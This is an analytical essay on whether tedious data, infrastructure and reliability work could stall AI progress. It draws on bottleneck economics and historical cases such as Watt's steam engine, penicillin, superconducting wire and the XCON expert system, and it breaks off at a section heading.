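# Whether AI progress could stall on unglamorous data and engineering tasks

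## What would it mean for AI progress to stall on tedious work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s. People usually credit better ideas about how to build the systems and far more computing power ("compute") to run them. Both depend on a lot of ordinary labour. People have to collect the text and images that a system learns from, remove the junk, write practice problems and check the answers. They also have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together and find the faults that turn up once in a thousand uses. Some forecasters think this labour could hold AI back for years, even if researchers already had every idea they needed and companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

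When people discuss a halt in AI progress, they worry less often about tedious work than about a missing concept or a shortage of chips, electricity or money. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a version of each of these more common worries. Extra compute and data may be unable to produce great research judgement, in which case the field would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design that all current leading models share. Or chip fabrication and the growth of the power grid may set the limit. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, and the essay does not name tedious work as a possible cause, although it allows for some barrier that nobody has anticipated.

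One way to distinguish these worries is by what would get a stalled laboratory moving again. A laboratory that is missing a concept needs a discovery, and one that is short of compute needs chips or money. If tedious work is the obstacle, the laboratory needs time and perhaps a few thousand careful people, and its managers could already write down most of what those people should do.

A stall caused by tedious work is hard to separate from one caused by a lack of ideas. If someone invented a system with much better sample efficiency, meaning that it needed far fewer examples to learn a new skill, much of today's data work would become unnecessary. A person who blames slow progress on data could therefore, with some justification, blame the lack of an idea for learning from less. The claim about tedious work is only that known methods would be enough if people did the work, whether or not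 a better method would make that work unnecessary.

### Schlep

Forecasters called such work "schlep" in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate about how soon AI would transform the world. The start-up investor Paul Graham traces the word to Yiddish in *Schlep Blindness* (2012) and defines it as "a tedious, unpleasant task". In AI it means tedious but necessary work that takes time and effort rather than a new idea. There are roughly three kinds.

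Data schlep is the work of obtaining, cleaning and checking the data a model learns from. Text from the web, for instance, contains the same passages many times over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists removing these duplicates among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. The idea is simple, but the work is laborious because it requires comparing text across an enormous collection of pages and deciding what counts as a copy.

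Infrastructure schlep is the work of keeping the machines and their software running. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was a single obscure debugging flag, and finding it required testing settings one at a time. The company estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days, and Claude did it in about two hours.

Reliability schlep is the work of removing rare failures from something that already works most of the time. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the company's models. These errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

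Both stories come from Anthropic, which sells the product that did the tedious work in each. They illustrate well what the work is like, but they are weaker evidence about who will do it in future.

### How a current model is made

Engineers build a large language model in stages, and each stage has its own tedious part.

The first stage is pre-training. Engineers start with a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it a very large body of mostly human-written text. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training software compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, and weeks or months on thousands of chips, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably. The tedious work is gathering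 and filtering the text beforehand, and replacing broken machines and restarting the run from a saved copy when something fails.

Post-training then teaches the model particular skills and behaviour. People write good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Another large part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error on simulated tasks, called RL environments, that have an automatic or expert-written score.

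A typical environment might hold a copy of a software project with a known bug. The model reads files, edits the code and runs commands, and the record of these steps is called a trajectory. Software then runs the project's tests. If they pass, the training process makes the choices in that trajectory more likely, and if they fail, less likely. Someone has to build all this and make sure that the copy of the project runs, the instructions describe a task that can be completed, and the scorer neither rejects correct answers nor rewards tricks. Code is convenient because programmers already write tests. For a legal brief or a treatment plan, an expert may have to write out what a good answer contains for each task. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy expects AI to take over tasks where a signal of success is clear and easy to obtain, as in chess or Go. In his own field, the study of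 turbulence, he says even the goal is unclear.

Finally, developers deploy the model as an agent. They wrap it in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's records, and calls it repeatedly, passing back the result of each action until the task is finished. A mistake that hardly matters in a single answer can ruin a task of several hundred steps, so developers spend much of their time collecting failures from real use, diagnosing them, and turning the findings into fixes or new post-training data.

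### Delay, slowdown and stall

People who say that tedious work will "hold back" AI may mean a delay, a slowdown or a stall. A delay is a one-time loss of time, after which progress resumes at its old rate. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate. A stall is a period of years with little or no progress.

A delay, a slowdown and a stall would have different effects on forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters often track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic says this length has been doubling roughly every four months, up from a previous pace of every seven. At the present pace, models would reach a goal five doublings away in 20 months. A one-year delay would make that 32 months and a return to the older pace would make it 35, so the two would be hard to tell apart. For a goal ten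 doublings away, the delay would turn 40 months into 52, while the slowdown would turn 40 into 70. In a stall, models would reach neither goal until something changed, and the old trend couldn't be used to predict when that would happen.

All three would look alike to people inside a laboratory during the first few bad months. This makes it easy to mistake evidence of a delay, which is usually plentiful, for evidence of a stall.

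### How a dull task can limit a whole field

It may seem odd that chores could restrain an industry with so much money and talent. The simplest account of how this happens comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

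S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a 100-week project includes 90 weeks of work that a new tool does ten times faster and ten weeks of work that it doesn't help with, the 90 weeks shrink to nine and the project takes 19. That is 5.3 times faster overall. The work the tool doesn't help with was a tenth of the project and now fills more than half of the schedule. If the tool did its part a hundred times faster, the total would fall only to 10.9 weeks, and even an infinitely fast tool could not reduce it below ten weeks, a tenfold speed-up.

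Duraisamy applies the formula to science and engineering. He supposes that AI could help with perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, while the rest is prototypes, physical tests, regulators and factories. Even perfect AI would then make the field only about 1.4 times faster. The 30% is an illustrative guess, and he adds that the shares may change once AI crosses some threshold.

Gustafson's law, a standard reply to Amdahl's law, is that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems, not just finish the old ones sooner. A laboratory that can write code ten times faster may write ten times as much, and gain something from the extra code even while its data team lags behind.

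AI progress could stall on tedious work only if much of that work stays in the slow share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies a formula of the same form to people working with AI agents, but there the slow share is the novel part of the job, and the agents speed up the routine subtasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert. Anthropic also sees judgement as the last thing left to humans and the "perspiration" as increasingly automated. If they are right, tedious work will be the first obstacle to disappear. Duraisamy's division only partly supports this, because he puts cleaning data and writing simple code on the side that AI can accelerate, but leaves much of the work of gathering new data, building infrastructure and checking results on the slow side.

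#### When one input can partly replace another

Amdahl's formula allows no trade between the fast work and the slow. In practice a laboratory short of clean data can spend more compute on dirty data and recover some of the loss. Economists describe such trades with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs, A and B, and equal weights, it is

Y = [½ A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

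Y is output, A might be compute, and B might be the supply of carefully checked training tasks. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a producer can replace one input with the other. If B becomes 1% more expensive relative to A, a cost-minimising producer raises its ratio of A to B by about σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either caps output no matter how much of the other is available, which is the strict meaning of "bottleneck".

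Let σ be 0.5. Both exponents then become −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (½/A + ½/B).

With A and B both at 1, output is 1. Raise A tenfold and leave B alone, and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Raise A without limit and the first term vanishes, which leaves 1/0.5, or 2. Ten times the compute buys less than twice the output, and no amount of compute ever buys more than twice. Other values of σ give very different results:

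| Elasticity σ | Output when A rises 10 times | Output when A rises 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Nobody knows which row is right for AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ between research compute and human labour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they used raw compute as the input, they got 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean almost no substitution. Whitfill and Wu treat both results with caution.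 The estimates also cover compute and staff as a whole, without separating dull work from interesting work. Tadepalli comes closer, with a model in which many research tasks complement one another, and sets σ among those tasks at 0.61.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to distrust such ceilings. The research organisation wrote it about compute, but much of the reasoning carries over to data. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of inputs varies by a factor of about two, and a forecast about AI has to stretch the curve over several factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to come out higher, perhaps because producers find new methods that make better use of whatever they have in abundance. And the CES function with σ below 1 describes a chain that fails at its weakest link, whereas there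 may be several separate routes to better AI, of which only one has to work. I find this last objection the hardest to dismiss

 where data is concerned, since a laboratory that cannot obtain one sort of training task can often try another sort, or have a model generate some.

#### What a lasting stall would require

Even a hard ceiling on output does not by itself cause a stall. In the example with σ at 0.5, output can never exceed twice B. If B grows by 10% a year while A is practically unlimited, the ceiling and output both grow by 10% a year. If B grows slowly, output does too, but it stops growing for good only if B stops growing.

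Economists who study automation in the wider economy reach much the same result. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) suggests that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still equal that of the remaining task. In the paper's simulation of the US economy, where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates for at least fifty years, but weak links slow the acceleration so much that annual growth is still only 2.5% in 2075.

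The effect of freezing B also depends on whether Y stands for AI capability or the pace at which it improves. If Y is capability, then freezing B eventually freezes capability. But Forethought and Tadepalli both let research inputs determine the pace of improvement, so a frozen B only caps that pace. Tadepalli adds that ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research effort. With constant effort, capability then keeps rising, but its growth rate keeps falling. Progress would truly stall only if the supply of tedious work fell to almost nothing, or if each new step required so much more of it that capability barely rose.

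Anyone who predicts a stall has to explain why the slow input would stop growing when so many people have reason to increase it.

### Why the work may go undone

One explanation is that people avoid tedious work. Graham calls this "schlep blindness" and thinks much of it is unconscious. His main example is Stripe, which handles online payments. For over a decade, he writes, every programmer who had to take payments online knew how painful it was. There must have been thousands of them, but when they started companies they built recipe sites and local event listings. Fixing payments meant negotiating with banks, dealing with fraud and complying with regulations, so, by Graham's account, they never considered the idea.

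Researchers also have other reasons to avoid tedious work. Simply Statistics' *Schlep blindness in statistics* (2012) describes the same tendency in universities, where developing a mathematical model, estimating its parameters and writing a paper is relatively straightforward. Scientists earn status from new methods, while a colleague who spent two years making the data usable may get only a line in the acknowledgements. In interviews, AI practitioners have made similar complaints about neglected data work.

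Large profits could still draw people into tedious work. Graham makes part of this argument himself when he compares unattractive ideas to undervalued stocks, because whoever takes them up will face less competition. The CES example shows how strong the incentive could be. With A at 10, B at 1 and σ at 0.5, a small extra amount of B adds a hundred times as much output as the same amount of A. A company in that position should be willing to pay very well for checked data or patient engineers, and high salaries would make the work's low status easier to accept.

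This reply seems to me mostly right about

 work that a buyer can specify and order. It is weaker where the work takes calendar time that money cannot compress. Duraisamy guesses that the protein data behind AlphaFold, the system that predicts the structure of proteins, took something like 100,000 PhD-years of effort to produce. It is weaker, too, where nobody has noticed that the work needs doing, or where it never reaches the top of anyone's list. Anthropic is not short of money or engineers, and yet it counts the 800 API fixes among jobs that would not have happened without Claude.

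Programmers put up with bad payment systems for more than a decade before Stripe dealt with the banks and the fraud and fixed them. If AI followed the same pattern, tedious work would hold up progress for a long time, but not permanently.

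## Which earlier technologies stalled on practical problems?

The history of technology has many stories like Stripe's, in which a known problem went unsolved for years because solving it was laborious. Most of them are weak evidence that such work can stall progress, since an invention can also go unused because nobody wants it, it costs too much, a government forbids it, or the original idea was incomplete.

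A technology counts as having stalled on a practical problem if its principle had been shown to work, at least in a laboratory, people could identify the practical task holding it up, and historians can date the delay and say what ended it. Concorde doesn't qualify because its engineering worked, and it carried paying passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003. Its problems were that it burned too much fuel for its number of seats and that the United States banned supersonic airline flights over land. Nuclear power in the United States is excluded for a similar reason. According to *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend.

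### Watt's steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. In 1763 James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of this engine when he noticed how much steam it wasted. Lumen Learning's *Boulton and Watt* dates his solution to 1765, when he condensed the steam in a separate chamber so that the main cylinder stayed hot.

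Watt's new engine needed a much more accurate cylinder. Newcomen's engines could use a rough one because a layer of water on top of the piston helped seal the gap. Watt could not use water because it would have cooled the metal, so his piston had to fit closely enough to hold steam without it. Foundries of the time could not make cylinders that accurate. Their cutting tools wobbled, and a cylinder could have the right diameter along its whole length and still be crooked.

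The success of Watt's steam engine depended entirely on stopping steam from leaking past the piston, according to *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a surviving part of John Wilkinson's boring mill. Wilkinson, an ironmaster, solved this problem when he built the mill around 1775. Watt was soon promising another engineer that a cylinder 72 inches across would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point. Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt* quotes a letter in which Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reports that orders are coming in and asks for a dozen bored cylinders.

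Watt's steam engine is one of the clearest cases of a technology stalled by a practical problem, but bad cylinders caused only part of its ten-year delay. Watt's first backer also ran out of money, and Watt spent much of the period surveying canals to earn a living. Wilkinson's boring mill, which solved the cylinder problem, was itself an invention that grew out of his work on boring cannon. More work with the old tools would probably not have produced a straight cylinder.

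Steam power also advanced without Watt. In 1765, the year of Watt's idea, the engineer John Smeaton designed a small Newcomen engine for experiments and began working out how to improve its seals and valves. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes the resulting engine, which Smeaton built at a Cornish mine in 1775. It produced 72 horsepower and replaced two older engines that had together produced 60.

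### Penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. The mould made very little of the active substance, penicillin, which broke down when chemists tried to extract it, and most researchers lost interest. In 1940 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey had enough to show that it saved infected mice. Their first patient, a policeman, improved for several days in February 1941. The team recovered penicillin from his urine to reuse it, but the supply ran out and he died.

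The Oxford team grew the mould on the surface of shallow trays of liquid, so they could make more penicillin only by filling more trays. An American government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, began working on the problem in 1941. Its staff fed the mould on a waste product of starch-making, which raised the yield, and searched for better strains, one of which came from a mouldy melon. To grow the mould throughout a deep tank, engineers had to force sterile air through thousands of gallons of liquid and keep out other microbes. Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to almost 1,700 billion in 1944.

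A practical problem held up penicillin for only the last four years of its sixteen-year delay. Before 1940, nobody had shown that it could cure an infection in a living animal, and few people were trying. After 1940, the obstacle was production. Governments and drug companies had strong reasons to solve this problem, but even with wartime money and priority, they took until 1944.

### Superconducting wire

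A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when it is cold. Until 1986 every known superconductor needed to be close to absolute zero, which in practice meant cooling it with expensive liquid helium. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found a ceramic that worked at a somewhat higher temperature. Within months other researchers had one that worked in liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. Newspapers predicted levitating trains and power lines without losses.

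Engineers then had to make wire out of a brittle ceramic. The material consists of tiny crystals, and a large current passes from one crystal to the next only if the two line up to within a few degrees. One group of manufacturers packed ceramic powder into silver tubes and drew and rolled them into tape, which tended to align the crystals. They were selling long lengths by about 2000. Another group gave metal tape a surface pattern, then coated it with a thin film whose crystals copied the pattern. They made kilometre lengths later in the 2000s. A 600-metre superconducting cable went into service on Long Island in 2008, and in 2021 engineers in Massachusetts tested a powerful magnet for fusion research that contained 267 kilometres of coated tape.

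Usable wire came 15 to 20 years after the discovery of these ceramic superconductors, and the cheap wire predicted in 1987 headlines has still not arrived. Physicists still disagree about why the ceramics superconduct, but this large gap in the theory did not prevent the practical work. Tedious work was only part of the problem, because somebody had to think of the patterned tape before anybody could spend a decade learning to make it by the kilometre.

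### Electric motors in factories

Writers on AI often mention factory electrification alongside such cases. Electric motors appeared in the late 1800s but did not transform factory production until about fifty years later, according to Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known account of this lag. By his figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only about half by 1920.

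Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors partly because of how they were built. In a steam-powered factory, a single large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and then rearranging the machines to follow the flow of work, which often required a new building. Owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to make these changes quickly.

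Factories were slow to adopt electric power even though it already worked. Motors and generators kept improving throughout those years, while factory productivity may have plateaued. If AI repeated this pattern, models would keep getting better while most businesses got little out of them. That would matter a great deal to economists, but it would slow AI progress only indirectly, for instance if disappointed customers stopped paying for the next generation of models.

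The two kinds of delay can overlap. According to Roots of Progress, steam engines took more than fifty years to spread widely through factories, partly because Newcomen's engine could only push back and forth. Factory owners who needed to turn a wheel got the best results by using the engine to pump water upstream, then letting the water drive a mill wheel. Better engines removed that obstacle, but owners still had to buy them.

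### The part that falls behind

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes called obstacles like the boring of cylinders reverse salients. In military usage, a reverse salient is a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the rest of an advancing army. Hughes used the term for a component that holds back a growing technological system. Thomas Edison's first power stations, for example, supplied direct current at low voltage, and the copper wires needed to carry it over long distances were prohibitively expensive. Customers had to live within about a mile of the station, however much generators and lamps improved.

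Hughes was mainly interested in how people respond to a lagging component. It attracts inventors and money because improving it brings the largest gain, much as a scarce input becomes very valuable in the CES example. Edison found a wiring scheme that needed less copper. Rival engineers then got around the problem with alternating current, which transformers could raise to high voltage for transmission and lower again at the other end. But people respond this way only when they can see what is lagging. Edison's staff could calculate the cost of copper, whereas an AI laboratory may not know that one neglected set of training tasks is limiting its model.

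Chip-making has kept advancing for more than half a century despite one reverse salient (a lagging part that holds back the whole system) after another. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 41% a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind this growth, measured as spending adjusted for researchers' wages, rose about eighteenfold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. Each unit of effort therefore produced about one-eighteenth as much growth as before.

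Chip manufacturers' effort to print finer circuits with extreme ultraviolet light stalled for years. In the late 1990s, many hoped to use it by the middle of the next decade, but the first commercial chips made this way did not appear until around 2019. A laser produced the light by hitting droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second, and for a long time the light was too weak for mass production. In the meantime, factories kept using the older light and exposed the same layer of a chip several times, which was slower and more expensive but allowed the circuits to keep shrinking.

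Bloom and colleagues count research of every kind, so their figures don't separate dull engineering from new ideas. They do show an industry in which practical difficulties kept getting worse and progress continued because effort grew fast enough to match. If effort had stopped growing, progress would probably have slowed, and stalled only much later, if at all.

### First-of-a-kind factories

Measuring how often practical problems hold up new technologies requires a sample of projects that were not chosen for how they turned out. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) came close to using such a sample. The US Department of Energy wanted to know why new energy plants cost more and produced less than planned. Too few synthetic fuel plants existed for a statistical study, so the researchers, who worked at the American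 research institute RAND, asked oil, chemical and mining companies for records of comparable plants. The companies were not to choose any plant solely because its costs or output had differed from expectations. Thirty-four firms supplied usable data on 44 plants, with about 400 items of information on each.

The analysis of costs covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Even after Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the owner wanted to build, the earliest estimates averaged only 49% of the final cost. By the time managers had to approve a full design, which usually meant committing to build, estimates averaged 78%. Most of the error was explained by how much of the technology was new and how little the engineers had worked out about the project.

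Many plants also produced less than planned. Planners usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. In the second six months after start-up, 22 of the 43 plants with production records were below 85%, and almost a quarter of the 43 produced half of their design capacity or less. The owners of many of these plants later lowered their expectations permanently.

Plants that took in or made mainly solids did worst. The 15 solids plants averaged 49% of capacity, against 84% for the 28 that handled liquids and gases. A simple equation accounted for 90% of the variation among all the plants:

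P = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33H − 4.1W − 17.9S.

P is output as a percentage of design capacity, and N is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially before. H is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that came from the records of earlier plants. These are the equations for how much energy and material flows through each step, and engineers use them to decide how large the equipment must be. Without records, they have to calculate the flows from theory. W is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the developers had with waste, and S is 1 for a solids plant and 0 for any other. Putting the averages for each group into the equation gives a rough breakdown of the gap:

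| Factor | Solids plants | Liquid and gas plants | Effect on the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New process steps | 1.86 | 1.64 | 2.1 |
| Balances from earlier plants | 26% | 69% | 14.2 |
| Trouble with waste (0 to 5) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Handling solids | yes | no | 17.9 |

Nearly two-fifths of the predicted gap therefore comes from missing measurements. The engineers had designs and money, but too few records of how the material behaved in a working plant. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the theory of solids was much less developed than that of liquids and gases, so better records might not have closed the whole gap.

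Each new step lowered expected output by almost ten points, whether the step was cheap or expensive. The total number of steps made no difference once the equation included the number of new ones. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the steps in such plants forming a chain, so the whole line may stop if one major unit fails. The nine plants without any new steps averaged 94% of capacity, and the rest averaged 66%.

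The equation probably looks more accurate than it is. Merrow and colleagues chose its four factors from a much longer list and had only 43 plants to test them on. Company engineers also rated each plant's trouble with waste after they knew how the plant had turned out. And the sample includes only finished plants, so it leaves out projects that owners abandoned.

Starting up was usually quick. Owners had planned for about three and a half months, and the great majority of plants finished within four, although the average was seven. Poor output could last much longer. Merrow and colleagues thought that a plant still running badly after a year was very unlikely to improve much without major rebuilding. They also pointed out that such a plant may still pay off for its owner, because later plants can use technology that has by then been proven. For AI progress, this is good evidence that first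 attempts run late, cost too much and sometimes never work as planned, but it provides little evidence about whether whole fields come to a halt.

### From invention to wide use

The newer study *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers a longer stretch of the process. The researchers measured how long 13 technologies took to get from a first laboratory version to wide use. These included power sources such as nuclear and wind, and consumer products such as mobile phones and video recorders. The researchers counted a technology as widely used once the number in use reached 20% of its peak, or 20% of the latest figure if the technology was still spreading.

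The median time to wide use was 32 years, ranging from 20 years for flat-screen televisions to 69 for cars. Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years, while those that needed a new market took 35.5. Four ways of generating electricity took longer, at 43 years. Physicists had known since the 1870s that light could produce a current in selenium, but the first practical solar cell came in 1954. Solar panels then took 37 years to enter the German market and another 18 to reach wide use.

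These figures mix too many causes to show that AI will also need decades, though they are sometimes used to argue that. Cars took 69 years largely because American incomes and the American population kept growing, which kept raising the peak that defined wide use. The British figure for gas turbines includes fifteen years in which European rules restricted burning gas for electricity. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, and they call their sample small. Decades are normal even for successful inventions, but these figures don't show how many of those years went on tedious work.

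### Do stalled technologies catch up?

Long pauses are common in technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) finds 18 plateaus, many of them decades long, in 11 series of measurements. The plateaus were identified by eye, without statistical analysis. A plateau can also occur because people stopped caring about a record, so the list does not show how often practical problems were the cause.

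A pause does less harm if faster progress afterwards makes up the lost time. In the CES example with σ at 0.5, ten times the compute raised output only to 1.8. If the supply of checked training tasks later grows tenfold as well, output jumps to 10. AI policy researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. They usually worry that a temporary ban on AI development would create one, because chips would keep improving during the ban and AI might leap forward when it ended.

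AI Impacts looked through several hundred charts for a precedent and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still from 1939, when war broke out, until 1947, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, jet engines improved in military aircraft and then became available to private buyers. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of rapid gains followed. Those gains did not quite return the record to its old trend, and it then stalled again.

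The essay excludes pauses with technical causes because they are a poor guide to what would happen after a ban, but they are a better guide to what would happen after a stall on tedious work. In one of its examples, the capacity of optical fibre rose steadily, paused while engineers worked on a new generation of the technology that needed three changes at once, and then caught up with its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also had bursts of rapid progress after slow periods. In both fields, however, new designs ended the pause.

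After Europe relaxed its rules on gas, gas turbines in Britain went from market introduction in 1990 to wide use in 1995, a shorter time than for any other technology in the study by Gross and colleagues. Britain was catching up with Japan and France, where manufacturers had been selling large turbines since 1970, so much of the practical work was already done when Britain started buying.

AI Impacts gives some reasons to doubt that AI would catch up after a ban, and two also apply to a technical stall. Investors and skilled people leave a field that disappoints them, and the people take longer to come back than the money. AI developers are also major customers for advanced chips, so chip-making might slow down along with AI. But in a stall on tedious work, laboratories that still had money would be free to keep working on the obstacle, so catching up is more likely than after a ban if the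 funding lasts.

### Cases chosen after the fact

Watt's steam engine, penicillin and superconducting wire are not a representative sample. The test for a true case requires an end date, which excludes technologies that are still stuck, and those would be the most worrying precedents. In 2018, for instance, nobody could have listed self-driving cars, because nobody knew when or whether their hold-up would end. The test also misses the many inventions whose practical problems someone solved in a few months, since few historians write about those.

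Problems also tend to look tedious once somebody has shown how to solve them, so people who search history for stalls on tedious work will find too many. Merrow and colleagues note that unforeseen problems in new plants often seemed obvious afterwards, with people making comments such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." Boring cylinders accurately likewise looks like a matter of careful workmanship to anyone who knows about Wilkinson's mill, but to Watt in 1770 it may have looked more like a missing invention.

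These cases still show that practical problems can hold up a sound idea for a decade or more. In each case, people also had another way to make progress, a pattern that is less likely to come from selective memory. Mine owners had Smeaton's engines, doctors had the sulfa drugs from the mid-1930s, and hospitals ran their scanners on the older superconductors and liquid helium. To stall a whole field, an obstacle would have to block every route at once, and none of these did.

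These examples don't show how likely a technology is to stall. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list technologies when they were first successfully demonstrated and then follow all of them, including those that never reached practical use.

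## Has AI been held back by data and upkeep before?

Expert systems are the example people cite most often when they argue that tedious work has held AI back before. Companies built these programs in the 1980s to imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules the specialist had supplied. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up on the first ones and found that most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were still thriving.

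### Getting rules out of experts

An expert system paired a general reasoning program, called the inference engine, with a knowledge base of if-then rules about one subject. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. It used several hundred rules linking symptoms and laboratory results to likely organisms and drugs. In a blind test on meningitis cases, outside specialists found 65% of its prescriptions acceptable. None of the five Stanford specialists in the comparison scored above 62.5%.

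A programmer, or "knowledge engineer", wrote the program's rules by interviewing a specialist and watching them work through cases. The engineer then ran the program on a new case, the specialist explained what was wrong with its answer, and the engineer changed or added a rule before they tried again. Specialists often couldn't state the rule they had just followed. It was also hard to find which rule had caused a mistake, so MYCIN's developers added a second program, TEIRESIAS, which the University of Calgary's *Advanced Information Systems* describes as a tool for explaining MYCIN's decisions and helping doctors correct its rules.

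Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He believed that a program's performance depended mostly on how much knowledge it contained and much less on how sophisticated its reasoning was. Engineers could reuse an inference engine in a new field within days, but the new field needed its own rules. These came slowly, from conversations between two scarce and expensive people, and faster computers did not speed those conversations up.

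### The upkeep of XCON

The best-documented expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made computers to order. Customers chose from thousands of parts, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out an essential one. DEC's technical editors checked every order by hand and couldn't keep up. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called R1 to do the checking. His paper *The Formative Years* dates its regular use in DEC's factories to January 1980. DEC renamed the program XCON.

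The first version of DEC's expert system had about 750 rules. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), DEC spent more than 50 person-years turning it into a dependable product with about 3,500 rules, and almost cancelled it three times because managers had expected an instant expert and it kept making mistakes. Staff sorted each reported problem by cause, such as a wrong parts description or a missing rule, and made a particular person responsible for fixing each kind.

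Slightly less than half of the added rules refined what XCON already did. The rest covered new types of computer or new jobs, such as planning where the cables should go. Much of the work could never be finished, because DEC kept bringing out new products. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new programming language it had designed to make upkeep easier.

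DEC had good reason to keep paying for upkeep. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* puts the savings at $25 million a year, and teaching material from the University of Auckland repeats DEC's claim of about $40 million. The sources are less precise about the cost. Auckland's figure is "many millions of dollars" for the whole system, and Bobrow and colleagues call the cost of maintenance high but "very worthwhile". A firm whose rules changed as often but which saved much less might well have lost money, so upkeep probably limited how many jobs were worth giving to an expert system.

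Later tools made such programs easier to maintain. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program at the telephone company AT&T that did a similar job for telephone equipment. PROSE kept all the product knowledge in one place, in a language that automatically flagged contradictions. The AT&T engineers say this made upkeep much simpler, though they were describing their own system. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and the engineers could not control when they changed. Compaq absorbed DEC in 1998, but software that checks complicated orders is now an ordinary business product, and somebody still has to update it when the catalogue changes.

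### Why the expert-system market collapsed

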